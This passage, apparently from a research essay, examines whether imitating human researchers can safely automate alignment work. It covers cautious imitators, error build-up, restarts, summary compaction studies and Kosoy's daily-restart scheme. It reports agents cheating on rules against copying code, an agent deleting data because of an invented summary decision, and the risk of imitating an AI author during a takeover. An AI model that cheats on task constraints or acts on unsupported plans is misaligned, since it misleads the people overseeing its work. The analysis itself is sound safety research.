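All of these results require a candidate that matches the human exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave the case of a close but imperfect match to future work. Because a candidate can take the whole history into account, the assumption can cover a researcher who learns, but only if someone includes a candidate that describes that researcher in the list.

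If none of the candidate models is true, the imitator can become confidently wrong. Suppose all the candidates agree, wrongly, that the researcher never rechecks an old result. The lowest probabilities then add up to 1, so θ is zero and the imitator does not ask her. Its weights change only when she chooses an action, so a fault that every candidate shares is permanent, and it builds up in later work just as it would without correction.

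Computation is a second obstacle. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator is computable if the candidates are programs that run in linear time, but nobody could run them all. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, and no description of a researcher would be that short. A long program also has a tiny starting weight, and since α has to be well below w, s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Training on the researcher's existing logs first would help by removing many wrong candidates before the run. In the best case, where each action rules out half of the remaining candidates, 19 actions would be enough to pick one out of half a million.

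A practical version would use a handful of neural networks and ask the human for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention an experiment by Menda and colleagues (2019) in which such a group of imitators proved more robust. But networks trained on the same logs are likely to share mistakes, and shared mistakes won't trigger a request for help because the networks agree.

The imitator may also ask about things that don't matter. Suppose two networks agree on everything except how often the researcher uses semicolons, with one putting it at 1 percent of tokens and the other at 1.5 percent. The lower of the two probabilities for each token add up to 99.5 percent, so the imitator asks a question every 200 tokens on average, or twice per day of work at human speed. If the imitator works ten times faster than that and each question takes the researcher 15 minutes, she spends five hours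 of every working day answering questions about semicolons. Engineers could have the imitator ask only about decisions that affect the research, but they would need a reliable way to recognize those decisions, and the theorems would no longer apply.

### Questions the human can't answer well

Both DAgger and the cautious imitator treat the human's answer as correct by definition. That is reasonable when a driver is shown a car at the edge of the road, since she can see the problem and knows how to steer back. It is less reasonable when a researcher is shown a log from day 200 of a project she never worked on. The work in the log may be based on a misreading from day two, and it may also include real discoveries that she hasn't had time to absorb.

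Engineers could ask her what she would do if she had written this log herself, or what she would do knowing that an imitator wrote it. If she had written it, she might well trust the old entry and plan a larger experiment, and training on that answer would teach the imitator to build on the mistake as she would. If she knew that an imitator wrote it, she would probably recheck the old results first. That answer is more useful, but it describes how she treats an imitator's work rather than her own. The theorems on divergence and unlikely events don't cover the second case, because they assume that her choices don't depend on whether she or the imitator took the earlier actions.

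For research, the second question is probably the better one, even though it makes the imitator less faithful. An imitator that makes more mistakes than the researcher should also check its work more often than she does. Lauffer and colleagues didn't tell their expert model that another model had written the first part of the run, but a human corrector could be told this and shown the raw scores. No published experiment appears to have measured how well researchers correct a log that has been going wrong for weeks, or how quickly their corrections get worse as the log gets longer.

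## Do restarts and shorter jobs keep errors from carrying over?

Cutting a long run into short jobs removes most of the build-up of errors if every job starts from a correct record. The researcher also doesn't have to correct a log that has been going wrong for weeks. But each job starts from the last one's notes, and studies of AI agents in 2026 found that such notes leave out rules and contain unfounded plans. Somebody also has to review the notes, and some research may not divide into short jobs.

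### Ten short runs instead of one long one

Take the worst case again, in which an imitator never recovers from a mistake. With ε = 0.0001, a single run of 10,000 steps loses about 37 percent of them. Ten separate runs of 1,000 steps lose about 48 steps each, or just under 5 percent in total. An error at step 500 now spoils only the other half of its own job instead of the remaining 9,500 steps. While errors are rare, splitting T steps into k equal jobs reduces the expected loss to about

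εT² / (2k),

so doubling the number of jobs halves the loss.

This assumes that every job starts from a correct state. Ten jobs on one project have to share results, so each one leaves notes for the next. Suppose that a job that ends off track misleads the next one with probability r. Let p be the chance that a job goes wrong after a good start, which is about 9.5 percent for 1,000 steps, and let b be the chance that a job starts off track. Then

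b (next job) = r · (b + (1 − b)p).

A job that starts off track loses all its steps. The table shows the total loss for jobs of 1,000 steps.

| Chance that a bad job misleads the next | Loss over 10 jobs | Loss over 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 12% | 13% |
| 90% | 28% | 46% |
| 100% (same as one unbroken run) | 37% | 90% |

Over a long project, restarting from notes is much better than not restarting, even if the notes pass on 90 percent of the problems. The project can recover at each handover, so the loss levels off at about 49 percent, no matter how many jobs follow.

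Restarts mainly help with mistakes that happen by chance. A fresh run has the same weights, so it will probably repeat any mistake that comes from them. With shorter jobs, the imitator also has to choose what to work on more often. If it makes most of its mistakes in those choices, shortening the jobs won't change the share that are wasted.

### Showing a model less of its past

An error can affect later work because a later step uses the wrong result, or because a record full of mistakes makes a model more likely to err. Sinha and colleagues tried to prevent the second effect in their running-total task by giving the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a sliding window of only its most recent turns. The model did better and kept going longer with smaller windows.

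A fixed window suits this task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from its past answers. Sinha and colleagues warn that such a window works only for tasks where nothing depends on the distant past. It also doesn't correct a wrong total. If the model writes 212 instead of 221, it adds the next number to 212.

If the imitator saw only the past week of the researcher's log, the misread result would be harder to catch. The original scores would be gone, but the remaining entries would still assume that the new method works. An imitator needs some way to keep old evidence when it drops other old entries.

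### What summaries lose

When the context is nearly full, most agents continue from a model-written summary of the work so far instead of the full history. Engineers call this compaction. It lets an agent carry out a long task with a short context, but Chen and colleagues note in their survey that it poses some risk to correctness.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how often agents had to summarize their work during long tasks, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each read about a million tokens. At the most frequent setting, the OpenAI models summarized 15 to 28 times per run on average. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 on reproducing papers at that setting, compared with about 0.60 when it summarized less often.

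These agents saved their work in files, so they could reread most of what a summary left out, but their instructions weren't saved this way. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: they couldn't copy the original, use the internet, or base their version on the original's code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Agents were told to include lasting constraints in their summaries, but once a rule had disappeared, nothing brought it back. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The lost rules don't explain why agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first summary.

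Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that people gave coding agents in real sessions. The next summary lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but about 36 percent of those about how to work or what to leave alone. A model imitating a researcher would have her general scruples in its weights, so a bad summary wouldn't erase them. But a decision made for one project, such as not looking at a set of test data until the end, may exist only in the notes.

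### What summaries add

Summaries can also introduce mistakes. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced 35 failed runs of an agent that used simulated apps. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in a summary. The agent's observations did not support 22 of these entries and contradicted three more. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, changed to show that he had not meditated today. The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no".

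Each summary contained about four unsupported plans and decisions. Only about 20 percent of them reappeared in the next summary, which suggests a low value of r, but the model kept writing new ones. Because of new errors like these, shortening the jobs can reduce the loss only so far. If each handover has a 5 percent chance of misleading the next job with a new mistake, and half of all bad jobs mislead the one after them, roughly 10 percent of the work is lost even when the jobs are very short.

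In a check by Min and Chen, about 91 percent of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92 percent of supported ones. Removing the unsupported entries still raised the share of tasks that the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved in all three attempts from 64 to 73 percent, though the share was 79 percent when the agent kept its full history. These tasks were short enough to do without summaries, so summarizing lowered performance without the benefit it would have on a longer run.

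The filter would not catch the misread result. It checks whether an entry has a source, and the claim that the new method helps by 0.4 points comes from a real table of scores. Min and Chen acknowledge that the filter lets through wrong conclusions drawn from real observations. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. To find them, a reviewer has to go back to the original records.

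### When to start afresh

The timing of a summary matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes problems with two common rules. An agent that waits until its context is full may have worked from outdated or wrong material for many steps, while one that summarizes at fixed intervals may lose information in the middle of unfinished work. A researcher would more naturally stop to summarize at the end of an experiment than after every thousand tokens.

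A more thorough restart clears the context completely and gives a new agent structured handover notes. Anthropic found this essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, because summaries alone did not stop it from wrapping up work too early as its context filled. The new agent depends entirely on what the notes contain. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports that hundreds of agents can work on the same code for weeks but still need periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

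These reports come from engineering practice and don't measure how much of the benefit comes from the restart itself. They may also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model builds in assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these stop being true as models improve. But even if a model could handle a very long context, drift away from the human it imitates would still be a reason to restart it.

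### The same morning, again and again

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, described a more radical kind of restart in reply to John Wentworth's warnings about imitation. The system simulates a researcher for a short period, then restarts the simulation from the same moment. After each restart, she has a written record of all her earlier work but no memory of doing it. In a more realistic version, the starting date moves forward with the real date. If each period lasts a day, a year of research becomes 250 predictions of a single working day.

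Daily restarts remove several kinds of distribution shift. The system never has to predict what the researcher would write in 2050, or how she would behave after two years alone. Each day it imitates her as she was in the training data, so a system with fixed weights doesn't fall behind a researcher who keeps learning. Within each day, the system's own text has little time to drift.

The scheme also reduces the risk that the system predicts an AI author instead of the researcher. If the system puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at 10 percent, spread evenly, the chance for any one day is about 0.03 percent. Kosoy accepts that a takeover could still happen during the simulated period. She considers this a milder problem, and expects it to shrink further if the system knows enough about the outside world to predict confidently whether a takeover will happen in that time.

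However, the notes are still unfamiliar, and they grow more unfamiliar each day. The real researcher has never found 250 days of work in her own style that she can't remember doing. If all the entries have the same date, that is also strong evidence that no ordinary person wrote them. Engineers could explain the arrangement at the top of the file, but the training data from her contains no example of how she would work after reading that explanation.

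Notes also carry much less than a memory does. Discussing a related scheme in which copies of a person consult one another, one commenter called the messages between copies tiny bottlenecks compared with what people pass to their future selves. A note can record that an approach failed, but it may not convey the sense of why similar approaches would fail too. That loss matters a great deal if Steven Byrnes is right that notes can't replace changes in the brain.

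Kosoy suggests occasionally asking the real researcher, to check that the predictions are still on track. This is easier than asking her to correct a continuous log, because the notes are the only information the simulated researcher had. Engineers could give her the same file one morning and compare her day's work with the imitator's. But if the imitator goes badly wrong on one day in 100, they would have to check about 300 days for a 95 percent chance of including one of those days. She would also remember earlier tests, so she could read the file with no memory of the project only once.

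### The price of each handover

Every restart takes effort, because the imitator has to read the notes and work out where the project stands. Suppose this takes as much effort as c steps of work, and each job has L steps. For every planned step, the restarts cost c/L and permanent errors cost about εL/2, as long as the notes are correct. The total is lowest when

L = √(2c/ε).

With ε = 0.0001 and c = 50, the best length is 1,000 steps, and the total loss is about 10 percent of the planned work. If catching up takes two days' work, or 800 steps at 400 tokens a day, the best length is about 4,000 steps and the loss rises to nearly 40 percent, still far below the 90 percent that an unbroken run of 100,000 steps would lose.

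Some projects have a much larger c. A researcher may spend three months learning how a model behaves before she can suggest a good explanation for it, and a successor with her notes might need almost as long. Week-long jobs would end before the useful work began. A complete record doesn't solve this, because a year's log of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, which would take a person five hours to read. The simulated researcher would have only three hours left in an eight-hour day. A shorter summary would bring back the problem of lost and invented entries.

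Results that Salle and colleagues collect from other work suggest that how well an agent can work from summaries depends heavily on the task. One agent that relied on summaries scored 70.5 on a web research test that required only a few facts from a large collection. It scored 0.1 on a test that required almost every line of the input. Fixing a list of bugs is probably more like the web research test, while finding one explanation for a year of puzzling results may be closer to the second test.

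Human review can be very effective, but it takes a lot of time. Suppose that 90 percent of bad jobs would mislead the next one, and a reviewer catches half of those cases. Over 100 jobs of 1,000 steps, the loss falls from 46 to about 12 percent. An imitator working at ten times human speed would finish four such jobs a day, so half-hour reviews would take two hours a day. A thousand copies would need 250 full-time reviewers. Each review would probably take longer than half an hour if the reviewer had to compare the notes with the original data.

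Wentworth's advice for an emergency assumes this kind of review. If models reached human-level general intelligence within a month and nobody could delay their release, he would ask them for future alignment research, even though he thinks this would probably fail. He would first ask for research from only slightly in the future and read it before requesting more, because it might contain warnings or a better plan than making further requests. Progress could then be no faster than people can read and understand the work. The readers would also keep learning from one request to the next, even if the model started afresh each time.
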